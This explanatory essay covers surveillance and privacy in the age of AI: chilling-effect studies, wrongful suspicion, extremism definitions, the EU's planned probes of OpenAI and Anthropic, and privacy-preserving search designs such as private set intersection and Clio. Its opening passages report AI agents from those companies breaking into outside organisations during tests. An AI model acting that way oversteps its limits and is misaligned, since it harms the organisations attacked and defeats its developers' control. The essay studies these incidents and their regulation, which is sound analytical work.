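How much privacy people lose depends on whom the identifier names. The signature on a request from ChatGPT's agent identifies OpenAI, not the user. Website owners can see only which company runs the agent, but a victim can contact OpenAI, which can find the user's account. If someone runs their own agent, they are the operator, so an identifier for the operator would identify them personally.

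Identifiers are also much more useful for finding the operator of a rogue agent than for catching criminals. OpenAI was slow to disclose the wiki case, but it announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion the day after discovering it, and Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents within about a week. Organisations like these would presumably follow a law requiring them to label their agents. This is a good reason to require identifiers from organisations that run powerful agents, but a weak reason to require them from everybody.

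### The European Commission's planned investigations

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By mid-October its AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information, after deciding the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

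The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine that company up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

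Both companies' agents broke into other organisations during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that legal experts disagree about whether the act applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers them, a company could escape the act's penalties when an unreleased model attacks outsiders during a test, even though that model may be more capable than any the company sells.

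## What monitoring costs those who are watched

When the European Commission demands test records from OpenAI or Anthropic, most of the burden falls on the company. Monitoring people puts the burden on those being watched, almost all of whom are harmless and few of whom can opt out. They may come under suspicion, or avoid reading or saying lawful things for fear of it. Some groups attract much more suspicion than others. Officials may also find new uses for the system, and a government that controls it may become very hard to remove. The evidence is good for some of these harms and thin for others.

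### Wrongful suspicion

Most people a detector flags are harmless. If an officer checks the flag and deletes it, the person may never know. The harm grows when the flag goes into a file and the file goes to another agency, whose staff can't see how weak the original evidence was.

In 2001, Canadian police who were watching another man saw him meet Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria. They requested a border alert that described Arar and his wife, without evidence, as "Islamic Extremist" individuals with suspected links to al-Qaeda. The next year, US officials detained Arar as he changed planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where he spent almost a year in prison and was tortured. A Canadian public inquiry cleared him in 2006, and the government later paid him C$10.5 million.

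AI companies can also report a user to the police without sharing the evidence. When Anthropic reported the San Francisco user who had mentioned buying a rifle, it refused to show the police his messages, citing its policy, according to Daniel Boguslaw of the *American Prospect*. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* adds that the company told police he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The police therefore had to judge the threat from the account of a company whose chief executive was the supposed target. Such a policy may protect users from casual disclosure, but in this case it led Anthropic to withhold messages that might have cleared the user.

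Companies also have more to fear from failing to report someone than from reporting someone needlessly. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, points out that they could be liable if they don't report a person who then commits a crime. He expects this pressure to make them report some people who "shouldn't be targeted at all".

### Chilled speech

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that somebody is watching and might hold it against them. Even a small chance of trouble may deter a reader who is mildly curious about dirty bombs, since they lose almost nothing by skipping the article. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the things people would otherwise have read or said. Researchers therefore run experiments or look for sudden changes in behavior when surveillance is in the news.

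Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied Wikipedia traffic before and after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. He used monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English articles on topics that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had listed as related to terrorism. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and used the gap between the lines to estimate the immediate effect.

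| Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism-related topics | 34% |
| The same articles without "Hamas" | 24% |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | 26% |
| Domestic security, such as government agencies | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The largest figure depends heavily on one article, the one on Hamas. Interest in Hamas rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, which distorted both trend lines. Without that article the drop is 24 per cent, and the general fall in Wikipedia traffic could account for 15 percentage points of that.

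The comparison with domestic security articles is also weaker than it first appears. Penney calls their 19 per cent drop statistically insignificant, but the p-value in his table is 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. When he adjusted for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the drop in these articles shrank to 7 per cent and was no longer significant, while the drop in the most sensitive articles stayed at 25 per cent. The difference between the two groups is 7 percentage points without this adjustment and 18 with it.

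The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care Penney took but notes that he counted only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. A gradual move to phones can't explain a sudden drop in views, but it might explain some of the decline over the following months, which Penney thought could be a lasting chilling effect. Penney acknowledges that he can't tell whether people read about the same topics elsewhere.

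Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews studied Google searches in 41 countries and found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that Marthews, who runs an advocacy group, had thought there might be an effect, while she had suspected there wouldn't be.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks. Each time, a participant had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection, and otherwise got one on the same topic that did not. After reading about data collection, people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion online, on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the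 topic fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23 per cent.

Some of the articles may have prompted this reaction. One described women who had deleted period-tracking apps because of abortion bans, so it gave readers an example of caution to follow as well as a reminder of surveillance. Participants who happened to receive more data-collection articles were not consistently less comfortable overall. There is therefore little sign that the effect builds up, although most participants received similar numbers of these articles.

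*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested the effect in Kazakhstan, where people have more reason to fear the government. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people and reminded some of them that the state might be able to see what they did online. The reminder reduced the response rate to sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. An assurance that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. The participants already lived under surveillance, so the experiment measured only the effect of being reminded of it.

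Not every study finds a chilling effect. Festic and colleagues cite an Austrian experiment in which teaching 500 students about data collection did not make them more cautious, and a Hong Kong survey that found no direct chilling effect on political expression after the national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they protected their privacy better and became more politically active.

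The average effect is therefore probably real but small, though it may still matter a great deal for unpopular ideas. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay by Schneier and Penney on Schneier on Security, gives the examples of same-sex relationships and marijuana, which became widely accepted only because some people could experiment while most others disapproved and it was illegal. The essay goes too far in predicting that AI surveillance could make social progress impossible, since effects of a few per cent don't support that. But none of these studies tested a system that could notice and punish every minor offence.

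### Unequal burden

A small average effect can hide large differences between groups. In Kazakhstan, the reminder cut sensitive answers by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by only 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that well-informed people know better which opinions are risky. If so, surveillance silences the people who have the most to contribute to political debate. Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and the less educated were generally less comfortable online, but found no consistent evidence that reminders of data collection affected them more.

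False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of its harmless members but only 0.1 per cent of other harmless people. The group will receive about a third of all false alarms. If each alarm leaves a record that raises the person's score next time, the gap will grow.

After the September 11 attacks, the New York police created a Demographics Unit to map where Muslims lived, ate, shopped and prayed. Its officers listened to conversations in cafés and wrote down what they heard. Muslims in the city bore almost all the harm from this surveillance. In 2012 the head of the department's intelligence division testified that the unit's work had not led to any terrorism investigations in his six years in charge. The police closed the unit in 2014.

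The same flag can also harm one person more than another. A wrongly flagged citizen may have to answer some questions, while an immigrant may lose a visa. DHS is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to watch immigrants, protesters and journalists, according to a report that Schneier and Penney cite.

### Who counts as an extremist

In April 2025, DHS confirmed that it was using software to search the social media posts of visa and green card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric and "antisemitic activity". Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) raises the question of how officials would define these terms, and whether public criticism of certain countries could lead them to label an applicant a terrorist sympathiser. DHS chooses the definitions, runs the search and decides the application, so there is little to stop it from using a broad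 definition.

An older DHS list shows how broad such a search can become. Penney chose his Wikipedia articles from the list's terrorism-related terms. These included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "Nigeria", "pirates", "nationalism" and "recruitment", so a student writing about Nigerian elections would match the list.

Governments define extremism in very different ways. Since 2024 the British government has defined it as promoting "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims, for example, to destroy other people's rights or replace parliamentary democracy. This includes some people who neither use nor encourage violence. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who are pacifists, as extremist in 2017, and what it called the "international LGBT movement" in 2023.

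Three simple definitions give very different results on hard cases:

| Case | Prepares or urges violence | Breaks the law for a cause | Wants to overturn the existing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner for a worldwide ban on advanced AI | No | No | Arguably |
| A protester who peacefully blocks the gate of a data centre | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A Jehovah's Witness who keeps worshipping in Russia | No | Yes | No |
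| Nelson Mandela in 1961, organising sabotage against apartheid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lone gunman with a private grudge | Yes | No | No |

Only the definition based on violence covers the gunman, and it also excludes the campaigner, the protester and the worshipper. It doesn't distinguish just causes from unjust ones. The United States kept Mandela on a terrorism watch list until 2008, nine years after he stepped down as South Africa's president. But police who use this definition will at least look for people who might hurt somebody, while the other two definitions mostly pick out dissenters.

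Broader definitions of a threat are tempting because opinions are easier to find than plans. Someone planning an attack may never post about it, while millions of people publish their political views. Software built to search public posts for signs of violence can therefore easily end up searching for opinions its owner associates with violence.

### The dispute over Anthropic and activists

Companies can also group activism with security threats. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic had advertised for an enterprise intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats including geopolitical instability ...", and others. Boguslaw argues that Anthropic is building a system to monitor people who oppose the rapid development of AI, and that it wants to predict incidents.

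Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone's behaviour is escalating. According to the *Journal*, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

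Boguslaw also found a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One of them, Keon Ellison, described an executive's visit to a large city where activists had planned a protest. Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about such events, gave his team an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward. The team changed the executive's route and used a service entrance at the hotel.

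That episode probably harmed nobody. Anyone may find out when a public protest starts and avoid it, which requires no information about individual protesters. Keeping a file on a named activist who has threatened nobody would be much harder to justify. The posting doesn't make clear which the specialist would do. The term "pre-crime" is the magazine's, not Anthropic's.

The wording is still a problem because it lists activism as a threat alongside terrorism and crime. Another Anthropic posting, *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, says the security team protects the company's "people, assets, operations, and reputation". A peaceful critic can damage a company's reputation without endangering anyone. If Anthropic means violence by activists, it could easily say so, and it could publish a rule against keeping files on people who have made no threat.

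### Function creep

*Function creep* is the use of a system beyond its original purpose. It happens easily because once the cameras or databases exist, each new use costs little, and refusing it can look like protecting criminals. For example, the NSA collected telephone records to fight terrorism, but analysts searched them for any foreign intelligence purpose.

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governed the surveillance of terrorists and serious criminals, but it also let local councils watch people covertly. In 2008, Poole council used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of their chosen school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. The family could challenge it because they had found out about it, which most people under covert surveillance never do.

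Police can also obtain data that a company collects for its own customers. Google's Location History recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. Police began asking Google for data on every phone that had been near a crime scene, a request known as a *geofence warrant*.

Bostrom's imagined Panopticon would have function creep built in. It is meant to stop mass destruction, but his suggestion that it could pay for itself depends on also using it against ordinary crime. A system used only to stop extremely rare attacks would be much harder to fund.

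### Necessity and proportionality

European human rights law limits surveillance through a test of necessity and proportionality. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with private life only if it acts under a clear law, has a legitimate aim such as national security, and can show that the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, the measure must meet a pressing need and must not do harm out of proportion to its benefit. If a less intrusive method would work about as well, the government should use it. The American telephone records programme would have struggled to pass this test, because targeted requests already gave the FBI most of the same information.

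In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a British programme that intercepted communications in bulk. The court held that bulk interception is not unlawful in itself and left governments wide discretion to decide whether they need it. But it required safeguards at every stage, from collecting messages to searching, storing and sharing them. The British system failed partly because a minister, rather than someone independent of the government, approved the warrants. The warrant applications also did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts needed no special approval to search for a particular person. The court did not require Britain to show how many attacks the programme had prevented.

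American courts instead ask first whether the government has carried out a "search". If it has, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant based on probable cause. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people traditionally lost this protection for records they had shared with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone company records showing a customer's movements over a week or more.

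The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection to a much shorter period. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant for data on phones within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google first sent anonymous data on all of them. The police narrowed the list in two steps, then received the identities of three people, including Okello Chatrie.

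On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that obtaining his location data was a search. Crocker and Lynch (2026), in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*, emphasise that even brief tracking now counts as one. But the court did not ban geofence warrants, which start with a place instead of a suspect (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). SC Media (2026), in *Supreme Court limits geofence search warrants, bolsters privacy rights*, expects that police will have to narrow their requests. The ruling still leaves room for a search that covers many innocent people, if a judge approves it.

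People who suspect that the government is watching them also find it hard to sue in the United States. Penney recounts that in 1972 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge based only on a "subjective" chill, and that in 2013 it called fears of NSA surveillance "too speculative". His Wikipedia study became evidence in the Wikimedia Foundation's later case against the NSA, and he defended its findings to the court in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). The courts eventually dismissed the case to protect state secrets.

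Neither the Fourth Amendment nor Article 8 directly restricts a private company's security team, because both limit only governments. European data protection law applies to companies too, and often requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they hold. The United States has no general federal privacy law of that kind, so an activist there has much less protection from a company than from the police.

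### Entrenched rule

Surveillance can help rulers stay in power by showing them who their opponents are. Rulers can then punish a few people instead of everybody, and others keep quiet. Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. Tucker notes in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that even East Germany kept files on only a little over a third of its people. Any clerk or informer might also refuse an order or leak a secret.

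AI weakens this check because a government needs fewer people to run the system. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes cases that Anthropic found by monitoring its own users. In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on people. In China, one office with an AI assistant replaced many teams of analysts who gathered intelligence on religious affairs. Exposing these projects is a benefit of monitoring to set against its costs, although a government that runs a downloaded model would escape Anthropic's monitoring.

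Surveillance can also weaken the organisations that might oppose a government. Computer Weekly reports on a 2026 United Nations study of activists and journalists in 84 states. Its author, Gina Romero, concludes that surveillance makes it harder to organise and sustain a movement. The study looked at people who had already been targeted, so it can show how surveillance damages a group but not how often this happens.

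This evidence does not prove that surveillance can keep a government in power indefinitely. Karpa measured survey answers, not whether a regime survived, and East Germany's government fell in 1989 despite its extensive surveillance. But its rulers also faced a freer neighbour, large protests and a Soviet leader who would not send troops to save them. A world government with automated surveillance might not face any of these.

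### Whether the risk could be worth taking

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes "the permanent blighting of our future potential", even if humanity survives. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would probably qualify, as the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Little evidence supports that number, but the possibility means that surveillance can't be treated simply as a trade of privacy for safety.

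One reply is that monitoring can replace harsher measures. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance could reduce crime and with it the need for severe punishments. He also imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, and governments raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the materials. Continuous monitoring might well be less cruel than that. But it replaces a harsher measure only if the government stops using that measure. An electronic tag can replace prison, for example, but a judge can also order one for somebody who would otherwise be free.

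He also replies that a system built calmly may prevent a worse one built in panic. The US Congress did pass the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks.

But the crisis may never come, while a system built in advance is dangerous from the start. Let *q* be the chance of a crisis that would make a government build such a system in panic, *b* the chance that a system built in panic leads to lasting tyranny, and *a* the chance that one built calmly in advance does. Waiting carries a *q* × *b* risk of tyranny, so building early reduces the risk only if *a* is smaller than *q* × *b*. If the chance of a crisis is 20 per cent, the system built early must be less than one-fifth as likely to lead to tyranny as the one built in panic. This assumes that a frightened government would leave the early system's safeguards in place.

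Bostrom adds that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to protect against mass destruction. An expiry date would reduce that risk somewhat, because the surveillance would end unless legislators voted to keep it. The American power to collect telephone records ended this way in 2020. But an expiry date would do little once a government controlled the legislature.

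## Designs that would reveal less about the innocent

Some researchers have tried to build protection into the technology, so that watchers learn very little about harmless people, instead of relying on legislators to let a surveillance power expire. Their designs work in different ways, but each can be judged by whether it limits what watchers see, whether it would stop a determined government from changing the rules, and whether it reduces false alarms.

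### Structured transparency

*Structured transparency* means arranging data so that a watcher learns only the permitted answer, and only with the required consents. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows a guard whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is in it. Most checks reveal more than they need to. Bar staff need to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but a driving licence also shows them the customer's name and address.

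A designer has to settle four things, which the table illustrates with a secret ballot and with the geofence warrant in the *Chatrie* case:

| Decision | Secret ballot | Geofence warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Voters | Google, from its customers' phones |
| What the system computes | The number of votes for each candidate | Which phones were near the credit union around the time of the robbery |
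| Who learns the answer | Everyone learns the totals, but not how anyone else voted | The police, who got anonymous data first and three people's identities later |
| Who must consent | Lawmakers, who set the rules for every election | One magistrate, who approved all the steps in advance |

The warrant revealed much more than who was near the credit union. Before naming anyone, Google was to give the police two hours of location data for the phones they had selected, including movements outside the area, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. A trail that ends at a house may identify the phone's owner even without a name.

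Trask and colleagues list five goals for a good design. Whoever does the calculation shouldn't see the data (input privacy), and whoever receives the answer shouldn't be able to infer the data from it (output privacy). Participants should be able to check that the data is genuine (input verification) and that the agreed calculation was run (output verification). Nobody should be able to change the arrangement without the consent of the people it affects (flow governance).

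Keeping data private can make it hard to check. An independent inspector could look at everything, but would be one more party who might misuse the data. Cryptography can sometimes avoid this problem by letting several parties calculate an answer together without seeing one another's data.

### Finding one phone on several lists

The FBI once looked for bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits by obtaining lists of the phones near three banks when they were robbed. The lists covered about 150,000 users, and only one phone was on all three. The FBI arrested its owner and proved that he was one of the robbers. It had also obtained the phone numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders, and no public procedure determined what it could do with them.

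*Private set intersection* finds the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the others. Phone numbers have to be scrambled using secrets that no single agency holds. If each number were replaced with a fixed code, a computer could work out the codes for all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look up the owners.

In a toy example, agency A's list contains the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and agency B's contains 5, 9 and 12. A chooses 3 as its secret exponent, and B chooses 5. To scramble a number, an agency raises it to its secret exponent, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. Each agency scrambles its own list and then passes it to the other, which scrambles it again.

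| List | Original number | After one scrambling | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A | 5 | 10 | **19** |
| A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 20 | **19** |
| B | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 13 |

The order of scrambling doesn't matter, because (*m*³)⁵ and (*m*⁵)³ both equal *m*¹⁵. The number 5 therefore becomes 19 on both lists, and nothing else matches. The agencies can then recover the 5 by each undoing their own scrambling. Anyone could break this example by trying every exponent, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes that impractical.

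Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describe a version for several agencies. A repository stores the phone lists under a layer of encryption from each agency. This encryption is random, so the same phone number looks different every time it appears, and nobody can compare the lists without permission. A search then goes as follows:

1. The agencies agree which lists to compare.
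2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a scrambling layer like the one in the example, using a temporary key.
3. Once all the agencies have done this, identical phone numbers look identical, but still nobody can read them.
4. The agencies count the matches. If there are far more than they expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can then read any of them.
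5. Otherwise, the agencies remove the scrambling from the matches only.

With three agencies and 150,000 entries, this took 10.5 minutes. The researchers' first version, published in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, took nearly two hours. Either would be fast enough for a criminal investigation that lasts days.

The protocol greatly limits exposure, but it produces the same matches as an open search, including those of innocent people. If an area had a million phones and each of three lists contained a random 50,000 of them, about 125 phones would be on all three by coincidence. Encryption would not help the police tell the robber's phone from these. They would see the count in step 4 before any names, though, so they could at least tell that the search was too broad.

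### Private contact chaining

Segal and colleagues extend the idea to contact chaining, which reaches a very large number of people after two or three steps. Their warrant specifies a starting phone number, a maximum number of steps, and a maximum number of contacts for any phone number the search continues through. The search can therefore reach a busy takeaway restaurant but can't continue through it to all the other customers.

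The agencies send the suspect's encrypted number to the suspect's phone company. The company returns the number encrypted with the keys of all the agencies, along with the number of each of the suspect's contacts, encrypted so that only that contact's own phone company can read it. The agencies forward each contact's number to that contact's company, which repeats the process for the contact's own contacts. At the end, the agencies have a set of encrypted numbers that none of them can read alone. They can compare this set with another encrypted list, such as the phones near a crime scene, and decrypt only the matches.

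If each person has 30 contacts, a three-step search reaches about 27,000 people. Segal and colleagues tested their system on 1.6 million users of a Slovak social network, divided among four imaginary phone companies. A search that returned 27,338 locked numbers took less than two minutes. A national phone network has many more users, but search time depends mainly on how many people the search finds.

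The second list reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of a cell of ten, eight plotters were among 5,625 people two steps from the suspect. Suppose somebody stole explosives from a warehouse while all eight plotters' phones and one in 1,000 of the innocent people's phones were nearby. Only the eight plotters and about six innocent people would be on both lists. Police with open records could make the same comparison, but they would see more than 5,600 innocent people's numbers in the process. Either search would fail if the plotters had left their phones at home.

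The protocol protects privacy only if at least one agency refuses to collude with the others, no phone company secretly helps an agency, and everyone follows the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining*, by Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, leaves open how to stop a rogue official from altering the phone companies' data to incriminate somebody. Such a false alarm would be particularly serious because the encryption would make the forgery harder to notice.

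### Hiding people's contacts with random noise

Even a search that names only guilty people can expose innocent ones. If police arrest one terrorist cell and then a second that had no contact with it, an observer might infer that police found the second through a doctor who treated members of both. In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) set out to prevent this kind of inference. A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016.

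Kearns and colleagues divide a social network into targets, who get no privacy, and protected people, whose contacts are private. The police don't know who is who, but can find out by investigating a person, and can investigate only a limited number of people. They start with a known target and investigate that person's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets they find, until they find no more. To find another group, they score everyone else by the number of contacts shared with the known targets, add a random amount to each score, and rank people by the result. The random amounts prevent any one protected person's contacts from affecting the order very much.

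The guarantee is a form of *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. Take two networks, *G* and *G*′, that differ only in the contacts of one protected person. For any set of possible results *S*:

Pr[result for *G* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result for *G*′ is in *S*]

The factor e^ε is the *risk multiplier*, and values closer to 1 mean better protection. Suppose an innocent woman would have a 1 per cent chance of losing her job because of the search if it used false contacts instead of her real ones. With a multiplier of 1.17, using her real contacts could raise that chance to at most 1.17 per cent. ε grows with the number of separate groups found, not the number of people. If each new group adds 0.05 to ε, as in the paper's experiments, finding 14 groups gives a multiplier of 1.92.

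The price is that the police may find fewer targets for the same number of investigations. Kearns and colleagues tested this on networks of film actors and of scientists who had written papers together, with targets chosen by a computer simulation. They give curves rather than a single rate of missed targets, because the loss depends on how the targets are connected:

| Arrangement of the targets | Effect of the added noise |
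|---|---|
| One group much larger than the rest | Almost no loss once the search finds that group |
| Several fairly large groups | A clear loss, though the search remains competitive |
| Only small groups | Both the private and the ordinary search find few targets |

The noise raises or lowers a person's score by an average of 20 shared contacts. A plotter who shares five contacts with a known cell would therefore hardly stand out, and one who shares none can't be found this way even without noise.

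The guarantee also covers less than most people would expect. The agency itself sees the whole network, so the noise protects people's contacts only from outsiders who observe whom it arrests. It also doesn't protect anyone from being investigated. Kearns and colleagues point out that police who investigated everyone would satisfy the guarantee perfectly, because they would not need the network. The model assumes that an investigation always gives the right answer, so wrongful arrests cannot occur in it, but the noise may lead the police to investigate more harmless people before they find a target.

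### Summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic uses a system called *Clio* to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), a model first describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that contain private information.

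In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. But Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the summaries tend to overstate safety problems, and it advises against using them to measure how common a harm is.

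This matters most when the harm is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 per cent. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations, and a handful of mistakes could double the figure or reduce it to zero.

Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It is better at finding organised abuse. It once revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic applies minimum group sizes and a final privacy check when it uses Clio for research, but turns them off for this kind of safety work, in which a small number of authorised staff can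 trace the results to individual accounts.

Clio helps reduce false alarms. Comparing its ratings with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers showed that the classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications, ordinary programming questions and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. Engineers can correct errors like these once they know which harmless topics cause them.

The privacy of the summaries is disputed. In 2026 Anthropic, which had renamed the system Anthropic Insights, gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from results it planned to publish, and the team could not identify anyone. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations and recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. Their simulated attacker already knew some facts about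 the target and could influence the data that Clio summarised. Anthropic considers such an attack too difficult in practice to be worthwhile. The real risk may well be far below 65 per cent, but the protection then depends on attacks being difficult, rather than on a mathematical guarantee like the one Kearns and colleagues offer.

Three outside research groups produced the published results, each using the system to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. Trask and colleagues describe this conflict between privacy and verification.

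Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a planned system for business customers that detects misuse while keeping the data in cloud storage the customer controls. This would prevent Anthropic from building up its own store of these customers' conversations. It would protect the customers' employees less, because their employer would control the records of what they typed.

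### Citizens watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, proposed the opposite remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anybody can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected powerful people to get surveillance technology even if the law forbade it, so he thought citizens would be safer if they could watch the authorities in return. Steve Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman later used the word *sousveillance*, meaning watching from below, for a similar idea.

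Citizens who watch those in power can expose abuse. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in 2020, the police first said he had died after a "medical incident". A bystander's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. But cameras don't reliably prevent abuse. A randomised trial of more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, found that body cameras had no detectable effect on how often officers used force. The police controlled that footage, so the trial wasn't a full test of Brin's idea.

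Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information does not give people equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identity card, seeing the officer's card in return doesn't let you arrest the officer. Mutual watching may still help where courts and newspapers can act on what citizens discover, but the police are already easiest to hold to account in those places.

Letting everyone watch everyone else would also expose harmless people to their neighbours, employers and former partners as well as the police. It would probably produce more false alarms. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users studied photographs of the crowd and wrongly named a missing student as a suspect.

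A narrower version would make only the watchers' conduct public. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford want agencies to publish statistics on their searches and eventually to notify the people they targeted. A duty to notify would let more people challenge unlawful surveillance, as the family in Poole did.

### Whether any design can bind a government

| Design | Does it limit exposure? | Does it stop a determined government? | Does it reduce false alarms? |
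|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Yes, for anyone not on every list | Only while one agency refuses to help | No |
| Private contact chaining | Yes, until the agencies unlock the numbers | Only while an agency and the phone companies stay independent | Only when combined with another list |
| Kearns and colleagues' search | It hides contacts from outsiders, not from the agency | No | No |
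| Clio | Mostly in research, much less in safety work | No | Yes, by revealing classifiers' mistakes |
| Full mutual watching | No, it increases exposure | It may make abuse harder to hide | Probably not |

None of the designs does well in the middle column. A government can order all the agencies to cooperate, or put them under one minister. It can also ignore the protocol and make phone companies hand over their customers' call records, which the companies still keep in readable form. Feigenbaum and Ford report another objection, that a compliant court could set the limit on a search so high that the agencies could unlock every record. They accept that this reasonably describes how surveillance works now, but argue that voters could demand something better.

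They also worry that their work could do harm. Officials might cite it as proof that mass surveillance no longer threatens privacy, though the work covers only two kinds of search. Agencies that come to rely on call records might also resist new phone networks that would not create such records.

Who holds the keys matters more than the cryptography. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies, one from each branch of government, which would give a court and the legislature a veto over the police. A party that controlled all three branches could still bypass this check. A keyholder in another country would be harder to pressure, but few governments would let foreigners block their police. Deleting old records is a more dependable protection, because a later government that demands the keys still can't recover deleted data.

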